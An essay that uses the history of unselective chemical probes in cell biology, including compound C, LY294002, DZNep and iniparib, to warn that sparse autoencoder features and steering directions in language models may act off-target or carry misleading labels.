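# Unselective chemical probes as a warning for AI interpretability tools

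## Chemical probes, sparse autoencoder features and steering directions

A chemical probe is a small molecule that biologists put into living cells to find out what a particular protein does there. Researchers use sparse autoencoder features and steering directions in a similar way, to raise or lower the numbers inside an AI language model and see how its text changes. In both fields, a researcher applies a tool named after a target, which is either a protein or an internal variable of the model. When the cell or model then behaves differently, the researcher concludes that the target controls the behaviour.

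Arrowsmith and Workman (2022), in *A conversation on using chemical probes to study protein function in cells*, complain that researchers commonly show that a compound acts on an isolated protein in a test tube and kills cancer cells, then attribute the cell deaths to its effect on that protein. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, describe a similar practice with language models, where researchers add a vector to a model's internal state and attribute the change in behaviour to the concept they named the vector after.

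This inference assumes that the effect ran through the target alone, a premise researchers often leave unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls a change to A "surgical" if it affects B only by a causal route through A. Its example of a change that fails this condition is a drug trial in which patients recover because of a placebo effect and the drug itself does nothing. Xu and Sun borrow another term from the philosophy of causation, "fat-handed", for an intervention that changes both the named variable and a second one that also affects the outcome. Any effect through the second variable is an off-target effect.

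The premise allows a tool to have many effects. Blagg and Workman (2017), in *Choose and Use Your Chemical Probe Wisely to Explore Cancer Biology*, point out that even a highly specific chemical probe can disturb a cell in many ways at once if its target protein sits where several pathways meet. Those disturbances are all evidence about the target because they all pass through it. The inference is undermined when the probe also acts on the cell through something other than its target.

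### Proteins, inhibitors and chemical probes

Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, such as speeding up reactions, passing on signals and holding structures together. A molecule's target is the protein it is supposed to act on. The molecule typically binds to a pocket on the protein's surface, and it is called an inhibitor if this lowers the protein's activity or an activator if this raises it. The word "inhibitor" doesn't describe what else the molecule does in a cell. *Systematic literature review reveals suboptimal use of chemical probes* (Sterling, Baker and colleagues, 2023) therefore reserves "chemical probe" for molecules that chemists have characterised well, and uses "inhibitor" for those they have not.

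Chemical probes are judged mainly on potency and selectivity. A compound is more potent if less of it is needed to produce an effect. For inhibitors, chemists usually state potency as the IC50, the concentration that cuts the protein's activity by half. A more general measure is the EC50, the concentration that gives half of the compound's maximal effect. Potency is separate from efficacy, which is how large the effect can get, so a compound that works at a trace concentration may still only slow its target slightly. Selectivity is how much more strongly the compound acts on its target than on other proteins. Sterling and colleagues list the usual thresholds as a potency better than 100 nanomolar on the isolated protein, at least 30-fold selectivity over related proteins of the same family, and action on the target inside cells at concentrations ideally below 1 micromolar (1,000 nanomolar).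 A chemical probe that cuts its target's activity by half at 20 nanomolar should therefore need at least 600 nanomolar to do the same to any related protein in that family.

Chemists also recommend testing two other compounds alongside each chemical probe. One is an inactive control, a nearly identical molecule that does not act on the target. The other is an orthogonal probe, which acts on the same target but has a different chemical structure.

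Few molecules have these properties to begin with. Blagg and Workman explain that a small, simple molecule fits weakly into many protein pockets, much as a small car fits into most garages. Larger molecules can be more selective, but chemists have to design them that way. According to Arrowsmith and Workman, several chemists and biologists typically need two or three years to turn a promising compound from a first screen into a good chemical probe, and in 2022 fewer than one human protein in ten had a compound that met even minimal criteria. Until someone has shown otherwise, the sensible guess is that a small molecule acts on several proteins.

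Biologists can also use genetic tools to stop or reduce a cell's production of a protein. CRISPR gene editing can disable the protein's gene (a knockout), while RNA interference destroys the RNA messages the cell uses to make the protein (a knockdown). These tools are often more selective than small molecules, but biologists still use both.

Chemical probes are useful partly because they act quickly, and the experimenter can often take them away again. *Approaches to visualize, quantify, and manipulate phosphoinositides in cells*, a review of laboratory methods, reports that a knockdown takes hours to days to show its effects, because the cell has to use up the protein it already has. The delay matters because living things adjust, and *Investigating impacts of the mycothiazole chemotype as a chemical probe* warns that animals that lack a gene from the start can acquire adaptations that hide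 what the missing protein did.

A knockout also removes the whole protein, which may do more than one thing. *Improving anticancer drug development begins with cell culture* gives the example of Mre11, an enzyme that cuts DNA and also stabilises a complex with two partner proteins, Rad50 and Nbs1. Suppressing Mre11 lowers the levels of both partners, whereas the inhibitor mirin blocks the cutting without changing those levels. Genetic removal can therefore be fat-handed too, since an apparent effect of losing Mre11 may really be an effect of losing Rad50.

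Chemical probes and protein knockdown work best together, as an example from Blagg and Workman shows. Certain tumour cells stop growing when researchers knock down a protein called SMARCA2. The protein has two working parts, a bromodomain and an ATPase, which uses the cell's chemical fuel. PFI-3, a selective chemical probe, blocks only the bromodomain, and it did not stop the cells growing. When researchers gave the knockdown cells altered versions of SMARCA2, a version with a mutated bromodomain restored growth, but one with an inactive ATPase did not. The tumour cells therefore depend on the ATPase. Knockdown alone could not have shown which part mattered, and PFI-3 alone might have led researchers to conclude that SMARCA2 was irrelevant.

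### Activations, features and steering directions

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates in turn. The numbers at any point in this calculation are the model's activations. In transformers, the design behind most language models, the layers communicate through what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result to it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

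Anything a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A researcher who adds a vector at one layer therefore exposes every later layer to it, much as a compound that enters a cell can come into contact with any protein there.

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret one at a time. Many researchers start from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard form, in which the SAE rewrites an activation $x$ as

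$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j .$$

Here the $d_j$ are the directions in a learned dictionary, $z_j$ is how strongly direction $j$ is active on this input, and $b$ is a constant. The SAE computes the $z_j$ from $x$ with a linear map followed by a step that sets most of them to zero. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| ,$$

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between them. For the model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions for activations of 2,304 numbers, with somewhere between 80 and 320 directions in use at a time.

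A feature, which some researchers call a "latent", is one direction of the dictionary together with the inputs that activate it. Training produces features without names, so a person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a short description of what they share, called a feature label. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) insist in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this description is only a hypothesis about what the feature does, and regret that researchers have commonly treated such hypotheses as conclusions. A further question is whether features are stable, meaning that a second training run would find them again.

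A steering direction starts from the other end, with a concept that the researcher has already chosen. *SteerCheck* (2026) traces the common recipe to work by Turner and colleagues in 2023 and Rimsky and colleagues in 2024. The researcher writes $n$ pairs of prompts meant to differ in the concept, runs the model on both members of each pair, records the activations $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ at one layer, and averages the differences:

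$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right), \qquad d = \frac{v}{\|v\|} .$$

Xu and Sun, for instance, gave their models moral dilemmas in two forms. One asked neutrally for a decision and the reasons for it, and the other asked for the same under a defined ethical framework, such as Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows. They recorded the activation at the prompt's last token, at layer 20 of 32, and used the mean difference between the two forms as the "Kantian" vector.

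Researchers then apply either kind of tool in the same way, by adding it to the activation while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha d .$$

The steering strength $\alpha$ corresponds to a dose, and a negative value pushes the model away from the concept. For an SAE feature, $d$ is the feature's dictionary direction. A researcher can also hold a feature at a fixed value $c$ by setting $\alpha = c - z_j$ at each token ($z_j$ and $\alpha$ are in the same units when $d$ has length 1). Setting $c = 0$ switches the feature off.

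This equation has no term for a target. The later layers receive $\alpha d$ and respond to whatever part of it affects their computations. Suppose the model represents some other variable along a direction $w$ of length 1. Adding $\alpha d$ then changes the value of that variable by $\alpha\,(w \cdot d)$, where $w \cdot d$ is the overlap of the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

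When a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on that overlap. For a dictionary of the size used on Gemma-2-2B, the bound is a typical (root-mean-square) overlap of about 0.02, which is small. A real dictionary may overlap much more, but having more directions than dimensions does not by itself make selective steering hopeless.

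The contrast between the prompts is probably the bigger worry. Xu and Sun observe that their two instructions differ in at least two ways, because only one asks for an ethical framework and it asks for a particular one. The mean difference contains both. Consistent with this, their Kantian vector behaved much like their vector for utilitarianism, which judges an act by the welfare it produces, and each vector moved the scores for both frameworks in the same direction.

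The word "probe" has different meanings in machine learning and chemistry. In machine learning, a probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to see whether some property can be read from them. Xu and Sun also use the word for one of their methods for making steering vectors, because it takes the direction from a classifier's weights. Chemists also use the word for labelled imaging reagents, which show, for example, where a protein is, and Arrowsmith and Workman ask colleagues to stop confusing these with chemical probes. The machine-learning probe resembles the imaging reagent because it reads without changing anything, and Sharkey and colleagues caution that it detects correlations rather than causes. From here on, "chemical probe" means the molecule, "linear probe" means the classifier, and "interpretability tool" covers SAE features and steering directions.

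### Research tools and treatments

An unselective compound can still be a good medicine. A drug has to be safe and work against the disease, and many drugs owe part of their benefit to acting on several proteins. Blagg and Workman cite a study of 392 oral drugs, each tested against about seven proteins on average, in which more than half had IC50 values under 1 micromolar for two or more proteins. This may not matter to a doctor, but a biologist who gives the same drug to cells would have trouble telling which protein produced the response.

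Drugs and chemical probes call for checks against different proteins. In Blagg and Workman's comparison, the important proteins for a drug are those whose disturbance would harm the patient, such as hERG, whose inhibition can upset the heart's rhythm. For a chemical probe, they are the proteins that could explain the result equally well. When a probe is used to study one cell-cycle enzyme, the other cell-cycle enzymes are the first to check.

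Steering has the same two uses. A developer who wants a more polite chatbot needs a direction that makes it more polite without making anything else worse. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) sets out criteria that suit this purpose. Efficacy is whether steering changes the intended property. Specificity is whether it preserves general fluency and benchmark performance, properties closely related to the intended one, and those related properties when conditions change. These criteria resemble safety tests for a drug. Good results on the closely related properties are also some evidence about which internal variable the direction acts on, but a direction could pass every test without that variable being identified.

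Selectivity matters once someone treats the result as knowledge about the model. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The fifth concerns causal use and requires an intervention to change behaviour "through the claimed pathway", so a change in behaviour alone is not enough.

Steering directions usually pass a weaker test, which is to outperform random directions. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared directions made from contrasting prompts with random ones scaled to disturb the activations by the same amount. Over 109 settings, the real directions shifted behaviour the intended way by an average of 0.124 on held-out examples, and the random ones by 0.001. Directions built from the same examples with shuffled labels also produced shifts near zero. The effect therefore depends on the direction and not only on the size of the disturbance. But random vectors rarely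 resemble variables closely related to the target, so this comparison cannot rule out those variables as the cause of the shift.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models with a direction meant to carry a particular task, and compared it with other directions of equal length. In a Llama model, the target direction had an effect of 0.824 on a normalised scale and the four comparison directions had effects between −0.316 and 0.085, so the effect was selective, at least among the directions tested. In a Qwen model, the target direction scored 0.544, while three structured comparison directions scored between 0.612 and 0.665. The target direction would still have been good enough for someone who only wanted the Qwen model to switch tasks, but the result is very weak evidence that the model relies on that direction for that task. The one random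 direction in the Qwen comparison scored 0.175, so an experimenter who had tried no other comparison would have called the target direction selective.

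## How unselective compounds misled biologists

Biologists have often called a compound selective after testing it against only a handful of other proteins. When chemists tested the same compound more widely, sometimes years later, they found that it acted on many proteins, some more strongly than its supposed target. Compounds have also misled biologists by acting on a different step of the same process, reacting with almost any protein, or disturbing the measurement without affecting the protein.

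### Many targets at once

Many of these cases involve kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off by attaching phosphate groups to them. Humans have about 500 kinases, which take the phosphate from ATP, the cell's chemical fuel. Most kinase inhibitors work by filling the pocket where ATP would bind. That pocket is similar in most kinases, so a compound that fits one often fits others.

Staurosporine, a compound made by bacteria, is an early example. In 1986 researchers reported that it blocks protein kinase C at nanomolar concentrations. This was important because it showed that a small molecule could block a kinase potently, and about 30 approved kinase drugs had followed by 2015. But as chemists tested compounds on larger panels of kinases, they found that staurosporine blocks kinases of nearly every kind. Biologists kept using it even though more selective inhibitors were appearing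 by then.

LY294002 appeared in 1994 as a selective inhibitor of PI3 kinase, which passes on growth signals. Blagg and Workman call it the best tool available at the time, but it binds PI3 kinase weakly. Its $K_i$, the concentration that would occupy half of the enzyme if nothing else competed for the binding site, is 1.6 micromolar. By 2005 chemists knew that it inhibited many other proteins at the concentrations needed to block PI3 kinase.

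Some of those proteins are not kinases. *Studying epigenetic complexes and their inhibitors with the proteomics toolbox* describes how a team at the company Cellzome fixed LY294002 to a solid support, exposed it to an extract of human cells and identified the proteins that stuck. The most abundant were BRD2, BRD3 and BRD4, members of the BET family, which helps control which genes are active. LY294002 bound them at around 1 micromolar, only two to four times more weakly than it bound PI3 kinase. LY303511, a closely related compound that does not block PI3 kinase, bound the BET proteins about equally well. This may explain why LY303511 had produced some of the same effects as LY294002 in earlier studies.

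The case of dorsomorphin, also called compound C, began with metformin, a common diabetes drug that makes the liver produce less glucose. Zhou, Myers and colleagues (2001), in *Role of AMP-activated protein kinase in mechanism of metformin action*, found that metformin activates AMPK, a kinase that responds when a cell is short of energy. To test whether metformin needs AMPK to lower glucose production, they screened more than 10,000 compounds for an AMPK inhibitor and chose compound C, which had a $K_i$ of 109 nanomolar. They tested it on five other kinases, saw no significant inhibition, and called it selective. They then gave rat liver cells 40 micromolar of compound C, and metformin half an hour later. Metformin lowered glucose production less than it did without compound C, so they concluded that it needed AMPK for this effect.

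The dose was nearly 370 times the $K_i$. Some of that gap is normal, because compound C competes with ATP. Zhou and colleagues fitted their measurements to the standard equation for competitive inhibition,

$$\frac{v_i}{v_0} = \frac{K_m + S}{S + K_m(1 + I/K_i)} ,$$

where $v_i/v_0$ is the enzyme's remaining speed, $I$ is the concentration of inhibitor, $S$ is the concentration of ATP, and $K_m$ is the ATP concentration at which the uninhibited enzyme runs at half its top speed. Setting the remaining speed to one half gives $I = K_i(1 + S/K_m)$. The more ATP there is, the more inhibitor it takes, and cells contain a lot of ATP. But a dose high enough to overcome the ATP in a cell exposes every other kinase to the same amount of compound, and Zhou and colleagues had checked only five of them.

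Another group later found the same molecule while looking for compounds that disturb the development of zebrafish embryos. It blocked the receptors for bone morphogenetic protein (BMP), a growth signal, and the group named it dorsomorphin because treated embryos developed too much of the tissue that belongs on the back. Suppliers then advertised the one molecule as an inhibitor of two different targets. *AMP-Activated Protein Kinase*, a 2020 review, reports that Bain and colleagues tested it on about 70 kinases, found that it inhibited at least ten of them more than it inhibited AMPK, and advised against using it to work out what AMPK does. *Mechanism and cellular actions of the potent AMPK inhibitor BAY-3827* (Fraguas Bringas, Ahangar and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the number rose to 34 on a panel of 119 kinases.

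The conclusion that metformin lowers glucose production by activating AMPK did not hold up either. In *Metformin inhibits hepatic gluconeogenesis in mice independently of the LKB1/AMPK pathway* (2010), Foretz, Hébrard and colleagues tested metformin on liver cells from mice bred to lack AMPK in the liver. The drug still lowered the cells' glucose production, and by more than in normal cells. The effect followed a fall in ATP, which the liver needs to make glucose. This shows that metformin can work without AMPK, although AMPK may still play a part in normal animals, because cells can adapt to the loss of a protein. Zhou and colleagues were right that metformin activates AMPK, but wrong to treat compound C's effect on glucose production as evidence that this activation was the cause.

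Their second piece of evidence failed for a similar reason. AICAR, a compound that activates AMPK, also lowered glucose production. Cells convert AICAR into a molecule that imitates AMP, the natural activator of AMPK, and *The mechanisms of action of metformin* (2017) points out that this molecule also affects another AMP-sensitive enzyme, which the liver uses to make glucose. AICAR, too, worked just as well in liver cells without AMPK. An inhibitor and an activator had both pointed to AMPK, but both were unselective. Chemists have since traced effects of the cancer compounds OTS167 and TH588 to off-target proteins.

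### An indirect effect read as a direct one

DZNep did affect the process biologists were studying, but at a different point from the one they assumed. Chemists described it in 1986 as an inhibitor of SAH hydrolase that works at picomolar concentrations, thousands of times lower than those of most chemical probes. Methyltransferases, the enzymes that attach methyl groups to proteins and DNA, nearly all take the methyl group from the same molecule, SAM. This turns SAM into SAH, which inhibits further methylation until SAH hydrolase breaks it down. Blocking SAH hydrolase can therefore disturb methylation throughout the cell.

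In 2007 researchers treated cells with the compound DZNep at about a million times the concentration needed to block the enzyme SAH hydrolase in a test tube. Methyl groups disappeared from several places on histones, the proteins that DNA winds around, including one where the methyltransferase EZH2 attaches them. The researchers suggested that DZNep had reduced the amount of EZH2 in the cells. Later papers treated DZNep as if it bound to EZH2 and blocked its activity.

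A larger drop in methylation would not have been stronger evidence that DZNep inhibits EZH2, because methylation falls whether a compound blocks EZH2 itself or the supply of methyl groups to all methyltransferases. Researchers needed to show that DZNep binds EZH2. Steering a model can create the same ambiguity. A direction labeled "honesty" could make the model admit more errors by making it more hesitant about everything, and counting admitted errors would not distinguish this from greater honesty.

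### Chemical reactivity

Most chemical probes sit in a protein's pocket and can leave it again. A reactive compound can instead form a permanent bond with a protein. If it reacts with something common, such as the sulphur in the amino acid cysteine, it will attach to many unrelated proteins.

Iniparib reached phase 3 trials, the last stage of testing before approval, before chemists had worked out that it was unselective. Its developers presented it as an inhibitor of PARP, an enzyme that helps repair DNA. Tumours with a mutated *BRCA* gene already have trouble repairing their DNA, and laboratory work with olaparib and other PARP inhibitors had suggested that blocking PARP would especially damage them. Iniparib's failure in breast cancer cast doubt on the whole approach of treating cancer by blocking PARP. Later studies showed that the body converts iniparib into a highly reactive molecule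 that bonds indiscriminately to proteins containing cysteine.

Blagg and Workman think this was avoidable. Iniparib contains an aromatic nitro group, which many experienced medicinal chemists distrust, and researchers should have studied its mechanism much earlier. Olaparib, which does inhibit PARP, has since been approved for women with *BRCA*-mutant ovarian cancer. Unselective compounds usually lead researchers to credit a protein with an effect it does not have. With iniparib, the danger was that researchers would give up on PARP, a good target, because a compound that barely tested it had failed.

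Researchers reported in 2005 that chaetocin, another natural product, selectively inhibited a methyltransferase from fruit flies. But its two disulfide bonds can react with proteins, or interfere with a test by exchanging electrons with the test's ingredients. Over the next few years chemists found that chaetocin acted on many other proteins, and in 2013 they showed that it forms permanent bonds with a large number of them.

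Reactivity can be useful when chemists design a compound to settle into the pocket of one protein before bonding to it, as the lung cancer drug osimertinib does. Such compounds still need careful testing. Ibrutinib was designed to inhibit the kinase BTK, and researchers attributed its effects on cells to BTK alone, but it turned out to bind several other proteins at the same concentrations.

### Interference with the assay

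An assay is a laboratory test that turns a protein's activity into a measurable signal, often light. A compound that glows, absorbs light or reacts with the assay's ingredients can change that signal without changing the protein's normal activity.

Resveratrol, a plant compound found in red wine, became famous as an activator of sirtuins, enzymes that researchers have linked to ageing. The original test measured how fast a sirtuin acted on a short piece of protein with a fluorescent tag. Resveratrol sped up the reaction on the tagged piece, but other researchers found no effect on the same piece without the tag. Chemists now list resveratrol's supposed action on sirtuins as an artefact of the test.

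Some chemical structures interfere with many different assays. Chemists call compounds that contain them pan-assay interference compounds, or PAINS. They include many flavones, a group of plant compounds, and epigallocatechin gallate from green tea, which researchers have used as an inhibitor of the kinase DYRK1A. Software can detect these structures, but Blagg and Workman caution that it also flags some compounds wrongly. They recommend repeating the experiment with an assay that works on a different principle.

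Greasy compounds can also cause problems by clumping together in water. Researchers reported that one such compound, apoptozole, binds strongly to HSP70, a protein that helps other proteins fold. When apoptozole is distributed between fat and water, its concentration is more than ten million times higher in the fat. Other researchers looked for binding between individual apoptozole molecules and HSP70 and found none. The molecules had formed clumps, which interacted with HSP70 non-specifically.

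Interpretability experiments also use assays. If a program scores a model's answers by searching for certain words, a steering direction that changes only the model's phrasing can change the score. Researchers can easily apply the check Blagg and Workman recommend by scoring the same answers with a different method.

### Why biologists kept using them

Publishing a compound's faults did not stop people from using it. The counts below come from searches of Google Scholar in 2015.

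| Compound | Used to study | Period | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LY294002 | PI3 kinase | 2014–2015 | about 1,100 |
| Dorsomorphin | AMPK or BMP receptors | 2014–2015 | about 300 |
| DZNep | EZH2 | the past year | about 250 |
| Chaetocin | histones | since 2014 | about 100 |

These searches also pick up papers that only mention a compound or warn against it, so the results don't measure how many papers reached mistaken conclusions. They do show that the compounds still appeared in the literature. A search over the same period for EZH2 together with any of four better inhibitors returned only about 400 documents. Blagg and Workman found 1,190 results for LY294002 and PI3 kinase in 2016 alone. They also found 336 for pifithrin-α as a tool for studying the protein p53, more than ten years after other researchers had discredited it.

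Chemical biologists have given four reasons why unselective compounds have misled biologists. Biologists struggle to keep up with which compound is best for a given protein, so they choose what others have used before or what is easy to buy. Some good chemical probes are not for sale, and some bottles contain the wrong compound. For example, at least 18 suppliers sold an incorrect form of the leukaemia drug bosutinib. Biologists also use good probes at concentrations so high that they stop being selective. Journal articles have also been a poor way to spread warnings.

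The first reason is that biologists often choose a compound by its citations or its place in search results, both of which favour older compounds (Licciardello and Workman, 2022, *The era of high-quality chemical probes*). Each new paper that uses an older compound then adds to its citations, which makes other biologists more likely to choose it.

Some recent papers still rely on these compounds. *Metformin reduces hepatocarcinogenesis by inducing downregulation of Cyp26a1 and CD8+ T cells* (2023) called compound C selective, used it at 80 micromolar, and concluded from the result that metformin acts on a particular gene through AMPK. The dose was twice what Zhou and colleagues used, and the paper repeated their reasoning 13 years after the work on mice without AMPK. *AMPK-mediated HCN4 channel phosphorylation contributes to age-related intrinsic bradycardia* (2026) lists compound C as an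 AMPK inhibitor and cites 30 to 40 micromolar as a working range. In *Activation of the protective arm of renin-angiotensin system enhances mitochondrial turnover* (2026), researchers planned to use dorsomorphin to test whether an effect depended on AMPK, but gave up because the long treatment reduced the cells' survival.

*The mechanism of the PI3K-AKT-mTOR signaling pathway in renal cell carcinoma*, a 2026 review, describes kidney cancer cells that received 20 micromolar of LY294002 for 24 hours. The cells made more of several proteins that help tumours evade the immune system, and the review attributes this to LY294002 blocking PI3 kinase. But the dose was about 20 times the concentration at which LY294002 binds the BET proteins. Those proteins help control which genes are active, so LY294002's binding to them is an obvious alternative explanation.

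Researchers can use a flawed compound more carefully. *Novel Roles of the GPI-Anchor Cleaving Enzyme, GDE2, in Hippocampal Synaptic Morphology* (2025) applied LY294002 to slices of mouse brain and considered four other kinases that it inhibits. The researchers ruled out three from what was already known about those kinases and the state of the tissue. The fourth, PIM1, can add phosphate to one of the two proteins they were following but not to the other, AKT. LY294002 lowered the phosphate on both, so inhibiting PIM1 could not explain the whole result. This is a much better argument than relying on the compound's name alone, but it covers only kinases and so leaves out the BET proteins.

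### The quality criteria

Chemists began to deal with the problem systematically in 2000, when Cohen and colleagues tested kinase inhibitors that biologists commonly assumed were specific. Many also inhibited other kinases, sometimes more strongly than the intended one. Chemists then published guidelines for choosing kinase inhibitors and, later, minimum criteria for chemical probes in general. Organised production of new compounds had not solved the problem by itself. A US National Institutes of Health programme released 64 chemical probes between 2004 and 2008, but Licciardello and Workman report that experts later had little confidence in a quarter of them.

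The usual thresholds for potency, selectivity and action in cells each exclude a different kind of bad compound. LY294002 is 16 times too weak to meet the potency limit of 100 nanomolar. Compound C, at 109 nanomolar, only narrowly misses that limit, but it falls far short of the required 30-fold selectivity, as does staurosporine.

Chemists must also test a compound on a wide range of proteins outside its target's family, because testing LY294002 only on kinases wouldn't show that it binds BET proteins. Binding outside the target's family is common. Suppliers have marketed BI2536 as a selective inhibitor of the kinase PLK1, but Blagg and Workman cite an IC50 of 25 nanomolar against BRD4, which makes it about as potent against that protein as compounds designed to inhibit it. They also cite a survey of 226 kinase inhibitors that had reached clinical use or trials, which found that 29 bound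 ferrochelatase, an enzyme involved in making haem.

The requirement that a probe act in cells at concentrations below 1 micromolar excludes compounds that cannot enter cells. GSK-J1, for example, inhibits certain enzymes that remove methyl groups from histones, but its electric charge largely keeps it out of cells, so chemists made an uncharged version that cells convert back into GSK-J1. The requirement also excludes compounds like DZNep, because researchers have to show that the compound acts on the protein they name. Separate rules against highly reactive compounds and compounds that clump together exclude iniparib, chaetocin and apoptozole.

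A short calculation shows how much protection the numbers give. If a compound binds a protein with dissociation constant $K_d$, the concentration that occupies half of the protein, then at concentration $C$ it occupies a fraction

$$\theta = \frac{C}{C + K_d} .$$

A compound that only just meets the criteria might have a $K_d$ of 100 nanomolar for its target and 3,000 nanomolar for a related protein. At the permitted dose of 1 micromolar, it would occupy 91% of the target and 25% of the related protein, so a compound that meets every threshold can still have a noticeable off-target effect. At 10 micromolar, it would occupy 99% of the target and 77% of the related protein, which makes it hardly selective. Conditions inside a cell will change the exact figures.

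Requiring 300-fold selectivity would leave chemists with far fewer chemical probes. *Chemical proteomics reveals the target landscape of 1,000 kinase inhibitors* (2023) tested 1,183 compounds from drug discovery projects and found reasonably selective ones for 72 kinases. *Polypharmacology is an enduring and nearly universal property of kinase inhibitors* (2026) examined another collection and found only 16 compounds that met a definition of a chemical probe based on potency and selectivity for a single target. It also calculated how each compound's molecules would be distributed among the kinases if all the kinases were plentiful. For most kinases, even the most selective compound would have less than a fifth of its molecules bound to that kinase.

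Progress toward selective inhibitors can be slow, as it has been for the kinase AMPK. Fraguas Bringas and colleagues tested BAY-3827, a much more potent AMPK inhibitor than compound C, on 140 kinases. At 0.1 micromolar, it blocked more than 90% of AMPK's activity, but also roughly 80 to 85% of the activity of two other kinases, PHK and RSK1. BAY-3827 is a clear improvement, but a biologist who uses it still has to rule out PHK and RSK1 as the cause of any effect.

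The standards therefore allow some imperfect tools. Licciardello and Workman accept a weaker "pathfinder" compound for a protein that has no good chemical probe, provided that researchers state its limitations, use genetic tools alongside it, and replace it when a better compound becomes available. *Toward target 2035* (Tredup, Ackloo and colleagues, 2024) describes the criteria of EUbOPEN, a European partnership of universities and drug companies. EUbOPEN allows concentrations of up to 10 micromolar in cells for compounds that block contact between proteins at a shallow surface, where tight binding is hard to achieve. Where selectivity is not achievable, the partnership assembles sets of compounds that each have several known targets, some of them shared. If an effect appears with every compound that hits a particular protein and with none that miss it, that protein is the likely cause.

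The main thresholds have not changed recently. *Recommended Tool Compounds* and *High-Quality In Vivo Chemical Probes for Protein Kinases Disclosed in 2024*, both from 2025, give the same figures for potency, selectivity and action in cells. The added criteria cover new kinds of compound, such as degraders, which make the cell destroy the target protein. A degrader molecule has to hold the target and part of the cell's disposal machinery together. Too high a concentration can work less well, because separate degrader molecules occupy the target and the machinery. Hartung and colleagues published criteria for degraders in 2023. *Unhooking the Hook* (2026) applied them to a compound that destroys the kinase Aurora A and keeps its maximal effect over a roughly 40-fold range of concentrations.

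Better criteria have not stopped researchers from using poor chemical probes. In its 2024 update, *The Chemical Probes Portal*, an expert-run guide to these compounds, described low-quality probes as common and a continuing source of incorrect conclusions.

### What good chemical probes made possible

Biologists paid little attention to the BET proteins until they had good chemical probes for them. These proteins contain bromodomains, pockets that recognise a chemical mark on histones. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and the Structural Genomics Consortium, a research partnership that makes its compounds public, developed JQ1 to block those pockets. JQ1 is potent, with an IC50 of 35 nanomolar on BRD4. Biologists could get it without restrictions, together with an inactive control. Other groups developed more BET inhibitors, including I-BET and PFI-1. Researchers soon used these compounds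 to study cancer, inflammation, viruses and male contraception, and within a few years several companies had begun clinical programmes on BET proteins.

JQ1 blocks every member of the BET family, so an effect of JQ1 is evidence about the family rather than BRD4 in particular. Biologists can still draw sound conclusions from JQ1 if they state them about the whole family. Licciardello and Workman attribute much of JQ1's influence to free access, so selectivity alone does not explain it. The consortium has since released more than 100 other chemical probes.

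A selective compound can also correct a belief that rested on a less selective one. Cancer cells had long seemed to depend generally on the kinase CK2, but its most widely used inhibitor, silmitasertib, also inhibits other kinases. When chemists tested a far more selective inhibitor, SGC-CK2-1, on a large panel of cancer cell lines, it slowed the growth of only a few. Licciardello and Workman think this result challenges both the idea that cancers generally depend on CK2 and the accepted account of how silmitasertib works.

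A good BET inhibitor, I-BET151, helped to show where LY294002 binds BRD4. The Cellzome team knew that the two bound each other, and earlier researchers had suggested that BRD4 contains a kinase-like region, so LY294002 might have been binding there. The team added ATP, which should have displaced LY294002 from a kinase pocket, but BRD4 stayed attached. When they added I-BET151, which binds bromodomains, BRD4 came away with an IC50 of 160 nanomolar, which showed that LY294002 was binding the bromodomain.

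## How a feature gets the wrong label

Many biologists assumed the label on a bottle of dorsomorphin accurately described the compound. Researchers can easily make the same mistake with features, because they often choose a feature by a label that someone else wrote.

### From activating texts to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, automated labeling because an SAE can have millions of features. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a language model and recorded where each feature activated. For each feature, they showed a second language model 40 snippets, marking the tokens that activated the feature and how strongly, and asked for a short description of the pattern. One feature activated on words such as "return", "retreat" and "regression", and its label described movement or change, often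 a reversal. To score a label, they gave it to a language model with a mix of other snippets and asked which ones would activate the feature. They estimated that describing a million features would cost $200.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes the standard procedure for labelling a feature. Researchers choose a label based on the texts that activate the feature most, then check it by steering the model with the feature at one typical strength. They accept the label if the model's text moves towards it.

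Any of these steps can produce a false label, starting with the choice of text. In one SAE with about 131,000 features, 15% never activated on the 10 million tokens of web text. When Paulo and colleagues switched to text closer to the SAE's training data, that share fell to 1%. A feature that activates rarely on the chosen text may get a label that fits only a small part of what it responds to.

The choice of snippets also affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples tends to produce a specific label that misses the weaker activations. Sampling evenly across all strengths can produce a label too vague to be useful. The snippets also usually share several traits, such as a topic, a tone and some recurring words, so the labeler has to guess which of them the feature responds to.

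A wrong label can still score well. Scoring tests whether the label predicts activation, and a label for something that accompanies the real trigger will predict activation well as long as the two occur together. A good score is also weak evidence that training found anything, since Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values did about as well as fully trained ones on some standard tests.

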